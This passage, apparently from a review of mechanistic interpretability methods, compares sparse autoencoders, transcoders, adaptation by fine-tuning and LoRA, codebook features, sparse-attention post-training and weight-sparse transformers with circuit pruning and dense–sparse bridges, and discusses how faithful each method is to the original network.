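However, the added normalisation can undo the penalty. For example, SoLU shrinks a concept spread over four neurons as (1, 1, −1, −1) to about (0.44, 0.44, −0.06, −0.06). Subtracting the mean, 0.19, and dividing by the standard deviation, 0.25, gives back (1, 1, −1, −1). Elhage and colleagues suspected that their models used this effect to keep features that no single neuron represents. In an informal, unblinded check of one neuron that responded to "left" and "right", they sorted about a thousand examples by hand and found many more unrelated weak activations after normalisation than before it. They warned that someone who looked only at the neurons before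 normalisation could wrongly believe they had seen all the features.

The Sparse Transformer rules this out, because TopK sets all but K activations to zero and no normalisation comes between TopK and the output matrix. But a neuron may still mean different things at different strengths. One neuron in the fourth layer fires most strongly on the colon or dash in phrases like "something they had never seen before:". It also fires weakly on words such as "that", "it" and "in" in unrelated sentences. The readability test gives such cases little weight because it samples active examples in proportion to their strength. Elhage and colleagues later became pessimistic about their own measure for a similar reason, as the strongest activations reveal little about the weaker ones. The constraint also covers only the MLP layers, so attention can still combine concepts in ways that no neuron records.

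### From a sparse network to ordinary ones

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) describes its artificial data as a lower bound for SAEs, because a method that fails when its assumptions hold exactly is unlikely to work on a real language model. By the same argument, the Sparse Transformer's negative result is some evidence about larger models. If a transcoder with the right width and sparsity misses many true neurons in a small model of children's stories, it would be surprising if a transcoder recovered everything in a large model.

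The argument isn't conclusive, because the Sparse Transformer is harder than an ordinary model in one respect. Its main version has 32 neurons per dimension of the residual stream, while GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3 4B have four. More crowded vectors are harder to tell apart, which may have hurt the SAE's performance in particular.

The positive results carry over less easily to ordinary dense layers. Such a layer isn't limited to eight active neurons and may have no single sparse description, so there is no clear equivalent to the transcoder finding 0.709 of the truth. The second experiment shows that compressing a sparse layer can produce mixed neurons, but ordinary layers aren't made that way, so it doesn't show that the mixed neurons in GPT-2 hide a similar sparse layer. Korznikov and colleagues also note that their model is too small to represent abstract reasoning or much knowledge of the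 world.

Large models may be moving somewhat closer to the sparse case. Many now use a mixture of experts, where a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP layers. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, tested 12 models on 58 concepts and found that a single neuron in an expert usually identified a concept better than a single neuron in a dense layer. The advantage grew as the models used a smaller share of their experts per token. But they tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent to it, then took the best result across all experts, which gave these models many more chances to have a good neuron. Korznikov and colleagues, citing other work, describe the active units of such models as mixed.

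## Adapting a trained network to a simplified part

The Sparse Transformer was constrained from the first step of training. More often, researchers start with a trained network, insert the simplified part, and train a little further until it fits. This is still a substitution test if they train only the simplified part, but it becomes adaptation if they also train the network's weights.

### Training an SAE through the frozen network

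An ordinary SAE learns to rebuild activations without any information about what the network does with them. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs on the network's output instead. They put the SAE's reconstruction into the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, ran the later layers with frozen weights, and adjusted only the SAE to minimise

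KL(ŷ, y) + λ Σ zᵢ

Here ŷ is the network's prediction with the SAE in place, y is its original prediction, and the second term is the usual sparsity penalty. This makes the substitution test a training objective. With the same number of active features, these end-to-end SAEs raised the network's loss less than 45% as much as ordinary SAEs did. The next table compares three SAEs from the middle of the network.

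| What the SAE learns to match | Active features per token | Features in use | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The output and all later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The SAE in the second row needs the fewest active features, but it changed the network's internal states much more than the first SAE did. Its activations were further from the original ones at every later layer, even though the predictions were about as good. Freezing the weights therefore doesn't guarantee that the network computes its predictions in the original way. An SAE can write a signal in a direction that a later layer can process but that the original network uses for something else, or not at all.

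Braun and colleagues had expected this risk, so they added the squared error at all later layers to the training loss (third row). This kept most of the gain in sparsity and brought the activations in late layers about as close to the original ones as an ordinary SAE does. It also made features from different random starts similar again. Both kinds of end-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary training.

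Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found that a short fine-tune is usually enough. Karvonen trained SAEs in the ordinary way and added the KL term only for the last 25 million tokens, rescaling it on every batch to match the squared error. This closed 20–50% of the gap in loss between the network with the SAE and the original. In Gemma 2 2B, the fine-tune matched or beat full end-to-end training on the same number of tokens, except for the sparsest SAE, which had 20 active features.

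However, SAEs with similar losses can have quite different features. On SAEBench, a collection of tests for SAE features, the SAEs trained end to end from the start did notably worse on several measures. One measure is whether an edit can change the country a model assigns to a city without also changing the language it assigns. Karvonen suggests that end-to-end training may find different features, which could be more faithful to the network but harder to read. The loss after substitution can't be used to tell which set the network uses.

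### Low-rank adaptation around a frozen SAE

The reverse procedure freezes the SAE and adjusts the network. Chen, Engels and Tegmark introduced it in 2025, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each trained weight matrix W in place and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + AB

If W is a 2,000 × 2,000 matrix, A might be 2,000 × 16 and B 16 × 2,000. Training then adjusts 64,000 numbers instead of 4 million. The correction has rank 16, so it can depend on at most 16 directions of the input and change at most 16 directions of the output.

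With Δ for all these corrections together and g for the frozen SAE, the objective is:

minimise over Δ:  E[ d( f(x; θ + Δ, g), f(x; θ) ) ]

The distance d is the KL divergence. The aim is to preserve the target's outputs, as in a substitution test, but the weights around g are now θ + Δ, so the SAE no longer sits inside the target network.

Chen and colleagues closed 30% to 55% of the gap in loss this way. With seven SAEs inserted at once, errors compounded and the loss was 7.83 nats. Adaptation lowered it to 2.78 nats, which raised the typical probability of the right token from about 0.04% to 6%. Much of the gain remained when they adapted only the layer right after the SAE.

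Karvonen notes that if the adapted layers come before an SAE with no fixed limit on active features, the network can learn to activate more of them, which improves the reconstruction but defeats the SAE's purpose. TopK SAEs prevent this by limiting the number of active features. With a TopK SAE in Gemma 2 2B, fine-tuning the SAE did slightly better than adapting the whole network and clearly better than adapting only the layers after the SAE. Fine-tuning the SAE also leaves the original network unchanged, which matters if the goal is to interpret that network.

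### Repairing a mismatch or learning a new route

One reason the loss can fall after adaptation is that the next layer learns to scale up the SAE's output, as in the twelve-layer chain. This can happen when the SAE has the right features but its output is always too small, which is a common effect of penalising large activations.

But the SAE may also drop a signal h that the original network reads, and keep another signal k that always equals h in the training data. The adapted layer can then learn to read k instead, which is a new route like the one through x1 in the two-input example.

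Karvonen's results lend some support to the first explanation. A low-rank linear map or a tiny extra network placed after the SAE achieved about 60% of the gain from fine-tuning the SAE. A rank-two correction to the SAE's own weights achieved more than half of that gain. Adding one of the extra parts to an already fine-tuned SAE brought almost no further gain. Karvonen concludes that all these methods correct the same simple error.

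The failure of the gains to add up is weaker evidence than it seems. Information that the SAE permanently discards puts a lower limit on the loss, so the gains from two unrelated corrections would also fail to add up once either had brought the loss close to that limit. The small size of the corrections isn't decisive either, nor is the fact that adapting the next layer brings much of the gain, because learning to read k instead of h takes only a rank-one change in a single layer.

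Comparing later activations, as Braun and colleagues did, would detect some new routes but not this one. Because h and k are equal in the data, every activation after the adapted layer can match the original exactly. A perturbation test would separate the two cases by changing h alone, before the SAE, in both the target and the adapted network. If adaptation only corrected the scale, both networks' outputs change by the same amount. If the adapted network reads k, its output doesn't change, because the SAE removes h.

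A useful control would be to adapt the network around a dictionary known to be wrong, such as one with random directions. If the loss recovered about as well, recovery would be weak evidence that any particular dictionary is correct.

### Four dictionaries in one network

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference*, ran an experiment that resembles a mild version of this control. They started with a published SAE for the middle of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 features and 20 active per token. They fine-tuned four versions of it on mathematics problems, the first with no penalty on overlap between the features' output vectors and the others with increasingly strong penalties. Then they froze those vectors and adapted the network and the SAE's encoder to them.

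All four networks solved about the same share of a set of school mathematics problems. If a network can adapt to any of four dictionaries, we can't tell from its accuracy which of them, if any, contains the features of the original Gemma. The four dictionaries share a starting point, though, so they may differ less than independently trained ones would. Miller and colleagues also trained on the text of the solutions rather than on the original network's outputs, which left the network freer to change than the method of Chen and colleagues does.

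They wanted to make edits more precise, and the dictionaries did differ in this respect. In 3,960 problems, they replaced the feature for one first name with the feature for another. The new name appeared in the solution 74.9% of the time with the strongest penalty and 62.2% without one. When they replaced the feature for "Mike" with one for aquariums, the network wrote about "Aquaman" and still correctly calculated how many pages he writes in a year. Side effects on the rest of the text and on other features fell slightly with the strongest penalty, but not with the two weaker ones. These edits support the feature labels in the adapted networks, but nobody made the same edits in the original network.

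Adaptation may also change what a network can do after the SAE is removed. Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025), in *Resa*, inserted a frozen SAE into a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters and trained low-rank corrections with the same kind of KL objective. They then removed the SAE and kept the corrections. In some cases the resulting model cost about one dollar to train and reached over 97% of the score of a counterpart trained by reinforcement learning. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions and answers, without an SAE, did not produce this ability.

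A pure repair would not make the network better at mathematics once the SAE is removed, so this result favours the second explanation, at least for this training set-up. But the starting model could already reason, so the 97% doesn't measure how much adaptation added. The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning also changed both the SAE and the training objective, so it's hard to tell which mattered.

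### Training the network and the SAEs together

In the 2024 post *SAE regularization produces more interpretable models*, Lai and Heimersheim went further by training the network and the SAEs together from the start. They trained a four-layer, character-level version of GPT-2 on Shakespeare, with an SAE before and after every transformer block. They added each SAE's reconstruction error and sparsity penalty to the usual loss, so training also pushed the network toward activations that a sparse dictionary can reconstruct. They divided the reconstruction error by the size of the activations, because otherwise the network could have reduced the error just by shrinking its activations.

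One reader of the post suggested that SAEs trained together with a network could look better than they are. The reply was that the original SAEs were quite good, and that fresh ones were used to show that the network's own weights had changed. Lai and Heimersheim trained fresh SAEs both on the regularised networks and on ordinary networks trained for the same number of steps. Across ten such pairs, the fresh SAEs generally did better on the regularised networks, though less reliably at the third layer. The advantage remained when SAEs replaced the activations at every layer at once. The regularised networks also made slightly better predictions, perhaps because the penalty reduced overfitting to a small dataset.

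These results confirm that the penalty changed the network, so a good dictionary for the regularised network is no guide to the one trained without the penalty. The better such a penalty works, the more the two networks differ. Lai and Heimersheim add that good SAE scores don't guarantee readable features, since a network could learn to pack several concepts into one feature, though they saw no sign of this in their own network.

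### Codebook features

An earlier method imposed a much tighter limit on an existing network. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) replaced each activation with the sum of a few fixed vectors, called codes. These are the k codes in a codebook whose directions are most similar to the activation's. Each code is either on or off, so choosing 8 codes out of 10,000 conveys only 91 bits, whereas a vector of 1,024 16-bit numbers can hold 16,384.

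They then fine-tuned the network and the codes together on next-token prediction, with a second loss term that moved the codes towards the activations they replaced. Neither loss term used the original network's outputs. With 8 codes for each attention head, a 24-layer network of 410 million parameters reached a loss of 2.74 nats on Wikipedia text, compared with 2.41 after the same fine-tuning without codes. A fine-tuned network with 160 million parameters reached 2.72, close to the loss of the larger network with codes.

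Tamkin and colleagues also trained the codes alone, with the rest of the network frozen, which makes this version a substitution test. The first two rows of the table give the percentage of next tokens predicted correctly, and the third gives the percentage of valid moves in an artificial system with 100 states.

| Network | Network and codes trained | Same, from random weights | Frozen network, codes trained to predict | Frozen network, codes trained to reconstruct |
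|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, 24 layers | 46.16 | 38.53 | 31.22 | 28.35 |
| Children's stories, 1 layer | 57.91 | 55.67 | 47.08 | 51.73 |
| State system, 4 layers | 96.39 | 52.35 | 58.48 | 43.44 |

Codes that work well in a fine-tuned network can therefore work badly in the original, and Tamkin and colleagues' interpretations of their codes apply to the fine-tuned network. However, the results for frozen networks probably understate how well codes can work there. On children's stories, the codes trained to predict the next token predicted it less well than the codes trained only for reconstruction, so training must have stopped well short of the best codes. Tamkin and colleagues say that they didn't tune these runs thoroughly.

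The second column shows that starting from random weights gave worse results than starting from the trained network, especially for the state system, so the fine-tuned networks reuse something from their earlier training. Accuracy alone isn't enough to identify what they reuse.

Interventions give good evidence about the fine-tuned networks. In one such network, for the state system with one active code per codebook, some codes were active only for particular states. When Tamkin and colleagues replaced these codes in the MLP layers with those of another state, the predictions shifted almost entirely to that state. But only 64% of this network's moves were valid, compared with 97% for the original, so the network they examined most closely behaved very differently from the one they started with.

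### Sparse attention by further training

*Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2026) limits how many connections between tokens a head can use, whereas codebooks limit what each head can pass on. Every possible connection has a gate. The gate between tokens i and j opens with probability σ(qᵢ · kⱼ), where q and k are the query and key vectors that already determine attention, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A closed gate sets the attention weight to exactly zero. The gates add no parameters, so a trained network can start from its existing ones.

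Further training then solves a constrained problem:

minimise  Σ E[number of open gates]  subject to  L ≤ τ

Here L is the cross-entropy loss, and τ is a limit set near the original network's loss. In practice, training minimises the number of open gates plus λ(L − τ). The multiplier λ rises while the loss is above the limit and falls while it is below, so training removes connections only as fast as the network can adjust. Draye and colleagues also found that it helped to add a term keeping the predictions close to the original network's. They trained all of GPT-2's weights, but used low-rank corrections for OLMo, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

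| Model | Original loss | Limit | Final loss | Connections kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.48 | 3.50 | 3.501 | 0.22% |
| OLMo 7B | 2.24 | 2.29 | 2.287 | 0.44% |

Draye and colleagues used texts of only 64 tokens for GPT-2. If the percentage counts connections to the same or earlier tokens, an average head keeps about five connections in such a text, and about one per token in the 512-token texts used for OLMo. The adapted OLMo's scores on standard benchmarks also stayed close to the original model's.

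The loss rose slightly, by 0.02 nats for GPT-2 and 0.05 for OLMo, although they describe this as retaining the original loss. The simplification itself probably raised GPT-2's loss by more than 0.02 nats, because further training on the same web text lowered the loss of Baroni and colleagues' fine-tuned control.

### Smaller circuits

To measure the effect on circuits, Draye and colleagues used pairs of prompts with different right answers. They ranked heads by how much each affected the model's preference for the right answer, kept the top ones, froze the rest, and counted how many heads it took to preserve 90% of that preference. To copy a letter in a repeated sequence, the original GPT-2 needed 61 heads and the sparse one needed 9. Across all tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

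The drop in connections is less impressive than it looks, because the sparse models have roughly 230 to 450 times fewer connections to begin with. The drop in heads is more informative, since the number of heads didn't change. When Draye and colleagues ranked the heads by their average importance over many prompts, the sparse GPT-2 needed more heads than the original on only one task, completing a span of years with a later year. They suspect that the sparse model uses different circuits for different prompts of this kind, in which case a small circuit for one prompt would not describe the task as a whole.

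They also trained CLTs on the original and sparse versions of GPT-2 to see which heads carry the influence of one feature on another. In attribution graphs for ten prompts, 90% of the strength of an average connection between features came from 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model than in the original. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried 80% of the influence from features for "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original.

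### Whether the sparse circuit was there before

Draye and colleagues describe what happened in two ways that have different implications for the original network. They write that much of attention's computation seems to be redundant, which could mean that the lost connections did nothing, so the sparse circuit was already at work in the original. But they also write that training lets the model "reorganise its connectivity", which means that the network changed how it solves the task.

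Some of the lost connections probably had little effect. Ordinary attention weights must add up to 1, so a head has to attend to something even when it has no useful information to move. A gate lets it switch off. But connections can also be redundant because several carry the same information. The original network may use all of them, and training may make the network rely on only a few, much as retraining moved weight from x2 to x1 in the two-input example.

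The evidence in the paper favours a real change, at least for copying. The same procedure that found 9 heads in the sparse GPT-2 needed 61 in the original. The procedure ranks heads one at a time, so it could have missed a better combination and a small circuit might still exist in the original. The listed GPT-2 settings also imply a long training run of about 20 billion tokens, over thirty times as many as Heimersheim used to remove normalisation.

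Draye and colleagues motivate their work with an example that makes the same point. They trained two small transformers from scratch to add two-digit numbers, one with a sparsity penalty. Both got the sums right. In the sparse one, each digit of the answer attended to the digits it depends on, and the next layer handled the carry. In the other network, information was spread over all positions. A clear solution in one network is therefore no evidence that another network with the same outputs uses it.

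The sparse GPT-2, however, copies letters with induction heads, which researchers had already found in ordinary transformers. These heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. Draye and colleagues also note that their account of the "opposite" prompt agrees with earlier work on attention. These similarities suggest that training kept some familiar mechanisms, but not that those mechanisms contribute as much to the model's output as they did before.

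A substitution test could answer the question more directly. One could record which gates are open in the sparse GPT-2, close all the other connections in the original, and measure the loss without any training. If the loss stayed low, the closed connections hardly mattered in the original. If it rose sharply, a perturbation test would still be needed to determine whether the original relied on their information or only on their usual contribution to the size of the residual stream. Draye and colleagues instead compare circuits found separately in each model, and they leave open whether applying a sparsity penalty from the start of training would produce different or simpler circuits than adding one afterwards.

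## Transformers trained with almost all weights at zero

Draye and colleagues made the attention of a trained GPT-2 sparse, but left open what a sparsity penalty would do from the start of training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) imposed sparsity from the start, on weights instead of attention. They trained small transformers to predict Python code while keeping nearly all the weights at zero. This limits how many connections each neuron has, unlike the Sparse Transformer, which limits how many neurons are active on each token.

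The constraint addresses a problem that remains even with a perfect dictionary of features. The residual stream has fewer dimensions than there are features, so most pairs of features end up with some connection. A note in the Transformer Circuits Thread describes interference weights, which are the connections that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They can be large even between features that never interact in real text. This makes the weights hard to interpret, because a reader can mistake interference for a meaningful connection, which can't happen where a weight is exactly zero.

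### Keeping only the largest weights

Training alternates between two operations:

1. Update all the weights with an ordinary optimiser.
2. In each matrix, keep the weights with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero.

The share of weights kept falls steadily during the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each update also changes the zeroed weights, so a zeroed weight can return if it is then among the largest. Gao and colleagues also leave every neuron at least four nonzero weights so that fewer neurons stop working.

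They also changed the architecture so that only the largest quarter of the activations pass through at several points in each layer. They added a dense table that adds a score for each possible next token based on the current token alone, so the sparse weights don't have to memorise common token pairs. A typical model has eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions.

For a model of a given size, more zero weights lead to worse predictions but smaller circuits. Increasing the total number of weights improves this trade-off. Training on more text generally doesn't, because it improves predictions but tends to make the circuits larger.

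### Cutting out a circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks. In most of them, the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of Python code. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and another is to decide whether a variable holds a set or a string.

For each task they looked for the smallest part of the network that can still do it. The unit of their search is a *node*, which is a single number such as a neuron's activation, one entry of a query, key or value vector, or one channel (entry) of the residual stream where a layer reads or writes it. An *edge* is a nonzero weight between two nodes. Each node has a mask m of 0 or 1, and its activation a becomes

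m · a + (1 − m) · ā

where ā is the node's average activation over the training data. The network's weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only the masks to minimise the loss on the task plus a penalty for every node kept. A final step rescales and shifts the output scores, because circuits cut out in this way are often badly calibrated.

The procedure therefore uses both kinds of test. The sparse weights are a co-trained constraint, and pruning the trained network is a substitution test because it replaces everything outside the circuit with constants.

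Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same pretraining loss. If size means the number of edges, part of this gap is automatic, because a sparse model has fewer edges. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) counted nodes instead, in two-layer models trained on children's stories. The sparse models still had smaller circuits on two of three tasks. On the third, the advantage was smaller, and one sparse model had none.

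OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes two requirements for a circuit. It should be sufficient, meaning it can still do the task when the rest of the model is removed, and necessary, meaning the model fails the task without it. Gao and colleagues tested necessity by ablating each circuit and keeping everything else, which badly damaged performance. Necessity needs a separate test because a sufficient circuit can have backups elsewhere in the network, as the "mirror" circuit in the Sparse Transformer did.

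### How the model closes a string

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to draw in full. It works as follows:

1. Two channels of the residual stream show whether a token opens a string with a single or a double quotation mark.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer turn these into two new channels. One is active for either kind of mark (the detector), and the other distinguishes the two kinds (the classifier).
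3. In a later attention layer, one head uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. Its query is nearly constant, so it attends to wherever the detector is active.
4. The head copies the classifier's value to the last token, where it raises the score of the matching mark.

The count of 12 fits this description if a channel counts once each time a layer reads or writes it. The MLP layer then has two reads, two neurons and two writes, and the attention layer has two reads, one query, one key, one value and one write.

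In an invented example, the attention score is 6 at the opening mark and 0 at 19 other tokens. The opening mark then gets a weight of e⁶/(e⁶ + 19), or about 0.96, so the head attends mostly to that token. If the classifier is +1 for a double mark, −1 for a single one and 0 elsewhere, the head outputs about 0.96 or −0.96. A longer string would weaken this signal but not change its sign.

Gao and colleagues separately tested the claim that the query is constant. Fixing the query at a constant on all the training data raised the loss by 0.000026 nats, compared with 0.000147 for setting it to zero. Treating the query as constant is therefore a good approximation, though it still causes almost a fifth of the loss increase from zeroing. They also checked the head's output channel on ordinary code. It was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere,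 but they say they picked this node because it was unusually clear.

### Counting brackets and fooling the model

In a second task, the model must close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole context and writes the result to one channel, which represents nesting depth. Later layers use the size of this value to determine how many brackets to output.

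The average falls as the context gets longer, even if the number of unclosed brackets stays the same. Suppose each unclosed bracket contributes 1, every other token contributes 0, and the model writes two brackets whenever the average is above 0.15. With two unclosed brackets among 10 tokens, the average is 0.2, and the model correctly writes two. With two among 20 tokens, the average is 0.1, the same as for a flat list of 10 tokens, so the model writes only one.

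Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and then produced it in the unpruned model by making nested lists very long. The errors tracked the activation of the depth channel. They also got the model to close a flat list with two brackets by using a specially written code comment. These results are better evidence for the circuit than its low loss on the task, because the pruning didn't optimise for them.

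The drawing of this circuit is less complete than the one for strings. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and it leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons with another 1,217 edges. Gao and colleagues also removed a layer that seemed only to amplify the depth signal, and scaled up the earlier signal to compensate. To justify this, they replaced the later layer's contribution with a linear function of the earlier one. The loss rose by 0.0007 nats, compared with 0.004 when they deleted the contribution. They warn that rescaling can hide superposition if used freely.

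The long-list attack also worked on dense models of similar ability. This is some evidence that dense models count brackets in the same way as the sparse ones, since a dense model that resisted the attack would have been evidence against it. But the attack could also work on models that use other mechanisms. Any head that counts by averaging loses signal as the context grows, whether the network uses one such head or combines twenty. A network with a different method might also do badly on lists longer than most of those in its training data.

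A perturbation test on the dense model would be more informative. If that model has a depth signal that shrinks as the list grows, restoring the signal to its value on a short list should make the model output the second bracket again.

### Circuits that pruning can invent

Pruning selects nodes for their performance on a task, so it may assemble a circuit that the complete network doesn't use. Drori tested for this with a nonsense task. After a sentence beginning like "when leo went to the woods", the right answer was "is" for male names and "when" for female ones. A circuit of about 30 nodes reached over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the sensible version of the task, where the right answer is "he" or "she". Thirty nodes is still very few for a task the model had no reason to learn.

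Drori also compared nodes in the pruned and original models. In one pronoun circuit, the original head attended strongly to the name, while the pruned head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the remaining value nodes were active almost only on names. In a circuit for recognising questions, one node separated questions from statements only after pruning.

The clearest failure was on sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". In all the prompts used for pruning, the two names had different genders, so a circuit could choose the pronoun by matching the first name's gender or by taking the opposite of the second's. When both names had the same gender, the original model was still right 81% of the time, so it can't have relied on the second rule alone. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached a low loss, but many of the resulting circuits used only the second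 rule. As with two inputs that always agree, the pruning prompts couldn't distinguish the two rules. The weights never changed, but choosing which nodes to delete was enough to create a different mechanism.

Normalisation contributes to this. Deleting nodes shrinks the residual stream, so the final normalisation amplifies what is left, and a few nodes can have the effect that many had before. When Drori held the normalisation scales at their original values, the circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. Holding the scales fixed improved performance on the same-gender sentences in one model but worsened it in another.

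Drori mostly set deleted nodes to zero. He suspects that using their average values would have given more faithful circuits, though the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name would then have had about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues also consider averages imperfect. A stricter test would replace each irrelevant node's value with its value on any other text, and would let nodes that supposedly have the same meaning swap values. Gao and colleagues' circuits don't fully pass this test. Many of their circuits still worked when each node was allowed only two values. This generally worked better in models with more nonzero weights, but circuits are smaller in models with fewer, so the two measures of simplicity favour different models.

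The problem can also arise in dense models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that circuits in ordinary dense models are already sparse if one counts neurons, and it tests them the same way, by setting everything else to its average. A commenter on Drori's post suspected, without having checked, that recent work on neurons had the same fault, and recommended having an adversary choose the masks, as in parameter decomposition.

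There is also evidence about sparse models that doesn't depend on pruning. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one MLP weight at a time to zero and recorded where the predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short program to recognise those places. The description passed if restoring the weight only there undid at least 75% of the damage, while restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%. They repeated the test on text that the language model hadn't seen:

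| Model | Nonzero weights that reliably pass |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M (dense) | 0.4% |

Drori's two models make the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training data. Part of the difference arises because single weights rarely have a large effect in a dense model, so there is less to describe. The programs describe only when a weight matters, not what it does. Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights don't reliably pass.

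### Bridges between a dense and a sparse network

Even a perfect account of a sparse model would leave the dense model unexplained. Gao and colleagues therefore also trained sparse models alongside an existing dense model, with *bridges* between the two. Each bridge translates one network's residual stream into the other's. There is a bridge before every attention layer and every MLP layer, plus one at the end.

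Write dᵢ for the dense network's residual stream at point i, and sᵢ for the sparse network's. An encoder fᵢ translates from dense to sparse, and a decoder gᵢ translates back. Training adds three terms to the sparse network's usual loss. The first makes the translations accurate:

Σ error( fᵢ(dᵢ), sᵢ ) + error( gᵢ(sᵢ), dᵢ )

Here "error" is a normalised squared error. The other two terms use hybrid forward passes, which start in one network and finish in the other. With y for the dense network's prediction, Sᵢ for running the sparse network from point i to the end, and Dᵢ for the same in the dense network, they are:

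Σ KL( y, Sᵢ(fᵢ(dᵢ)) )

Σ KL( y, Dᵢ(gᵢ(sᵢ)) )

In the first kind of pass, the dense network runs up to point i, the encoder translates its state, and the sparse network runs the remaining layers. The second kind starts in the sparse network and switches to the dense one. Both should produce the prediction the dense network would make by itself. Ideally, training would cover every mixture of dense and sparse layers, but a network with just four attention and four MLP layers has 2⁸, or 256, mixtures. Gao and colleagues use only passes with a single switch.

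These terms make the test depend on the target network again. The target's weights produce the states dᵢ and the predictions y, and they also do part of the computing in the hybrid passes. Each hybrid pass is a substitution test in which a stretch of the sparse network replaces a stretch of the dense one. If the passes work well, they support the claim that this sparse network can take over from the target at any layer, which is stronger than the claim that some sparse network can do the task.

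Because the two networks have to agree at every layer, the sparse network also has less room to use a different method, as in Olah's sorting example. But a sparse layer can still match the dense layer's output while computing it from the wrong part of the residual stream, because the stream keeps earlier information. In the logic network built by Lange's group, the second layer could compute its result i from the original inputs instead of the intermediate values e, f, g and h. Every hybrid pass on normal data would still agree, because the inputs and intermediate values are always consistent in that data.

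A limit on nonzero weights favours the true second step over the one-step circuit described earlier, which a penalty on active features favoured. The true second step computes i from the four intermediate values with one neuron, which has four input weights and one output weight. The one-step circuit takes four neurons with four input weights each and four output weights, 20 in total instead of 5. In other networks the true mechanism may need more weights than some alternative, so a limit on weights won't always favour it.

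### Two steering experiments

To test the bridges, Gao and colleagues changed a node in the sparse network and translated the change into the dense one. They chose a node that was important for a task and had a readable meaning. At each token t, they took its activation aₜ on the actual prompt and its activation aₜ′ on a prompt with the opposite answer. They then added this vector to the dense network's activations:

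strength · (aₜ′ − aₜ) · v

Here v is the bridge's translation of that node into the dense network, corrected for the different sizes of the two residual streams. The strength runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (the full difference).

Both experiments used the same four-layer dense model, but each used a different bridged sparse model. In the first, the node just before the last attention layer distinguished single from double quotation marks. The prompt contained a double-quoted string, and the translated change moved the node towards its value for a single-quoted one. The dense model's probability of writing a single quotation mark rose steeply.

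The second experiment tested how the model ends a line of Python, where `while True` is followed by a colon and `return True` by a new line. The node was strongly negative throughout lines beginning with "if", "while" or "except". On a prompt ending in `return True`, Gao and colleagues moved it towards its value for `while True`. This made the dense model more likely to predict a colon, but the effect was less steep than in the first experiment. They interpret the result as a partial edit of what the dense model represents about the line.

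These interventions act on the network being interpreted, so they are more relevant than the sparse model's own scores. They show that the dense model uses directions that match two of the sparse model's nodes, but not that it computes those directions with the same neurons and heads or uses them in the same way afterwards. One could probably find a direction for quotation marks without a sparse model, by averaging the difference between the dense model's activations on the two kinds of string. Comparing the bridge's direction with that one would show what the sparse model adds.

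Editing the circuit's other nodes would test the interpretation further. For example, if the dense model also has a quote detector that guides attention, activating it on the wrong token should make the last layer copy information from that token.

Gao and colleagues call their bridge results preliminary, and later work has added little. The model card for *ss_bridges_d1024_f0.015625* describes a two-layer sparse model with bridges to a smaller dense one, trained by the same procedure. Drori also trained the models for the faithfulness experiments with bridges, but did not use the bridges in any of the results and regretted the added complexity.

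### Sparse weights without a second network

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid training a separate sparse model. They approximate a weight matrix W of an existing network by the product of two sparse matrices, A and B:

minimise  E‖hW − hAB‖²  with at most K nonzero entries in A and B

Here h is an input that the layer receives on real text. Each unit between A and B reads a few entries of the input and writes to a few entries of the output. The units resemble those of parameter decomposition, but each has few connections, and no learned network determines which units matter.

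Yan and colleagues replaced one matrix at a time and matched the loss of transcoders with less than 1% of the data. In models of up to 27 billion parameters, the resulting circuits generally needed fewer connections to be sufficient and necessary. This is a substitution test because the rest of the target model stays unchanged.

Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small is less clearly a post-hoc substitution and closer to adaptation. The errors from the replacements add up, so the nonzero entries are trained further to predict the next token. This training no longer uses the original network's outputs, and by that stage little of that network remains besides its embeddings, biases and normalisation.

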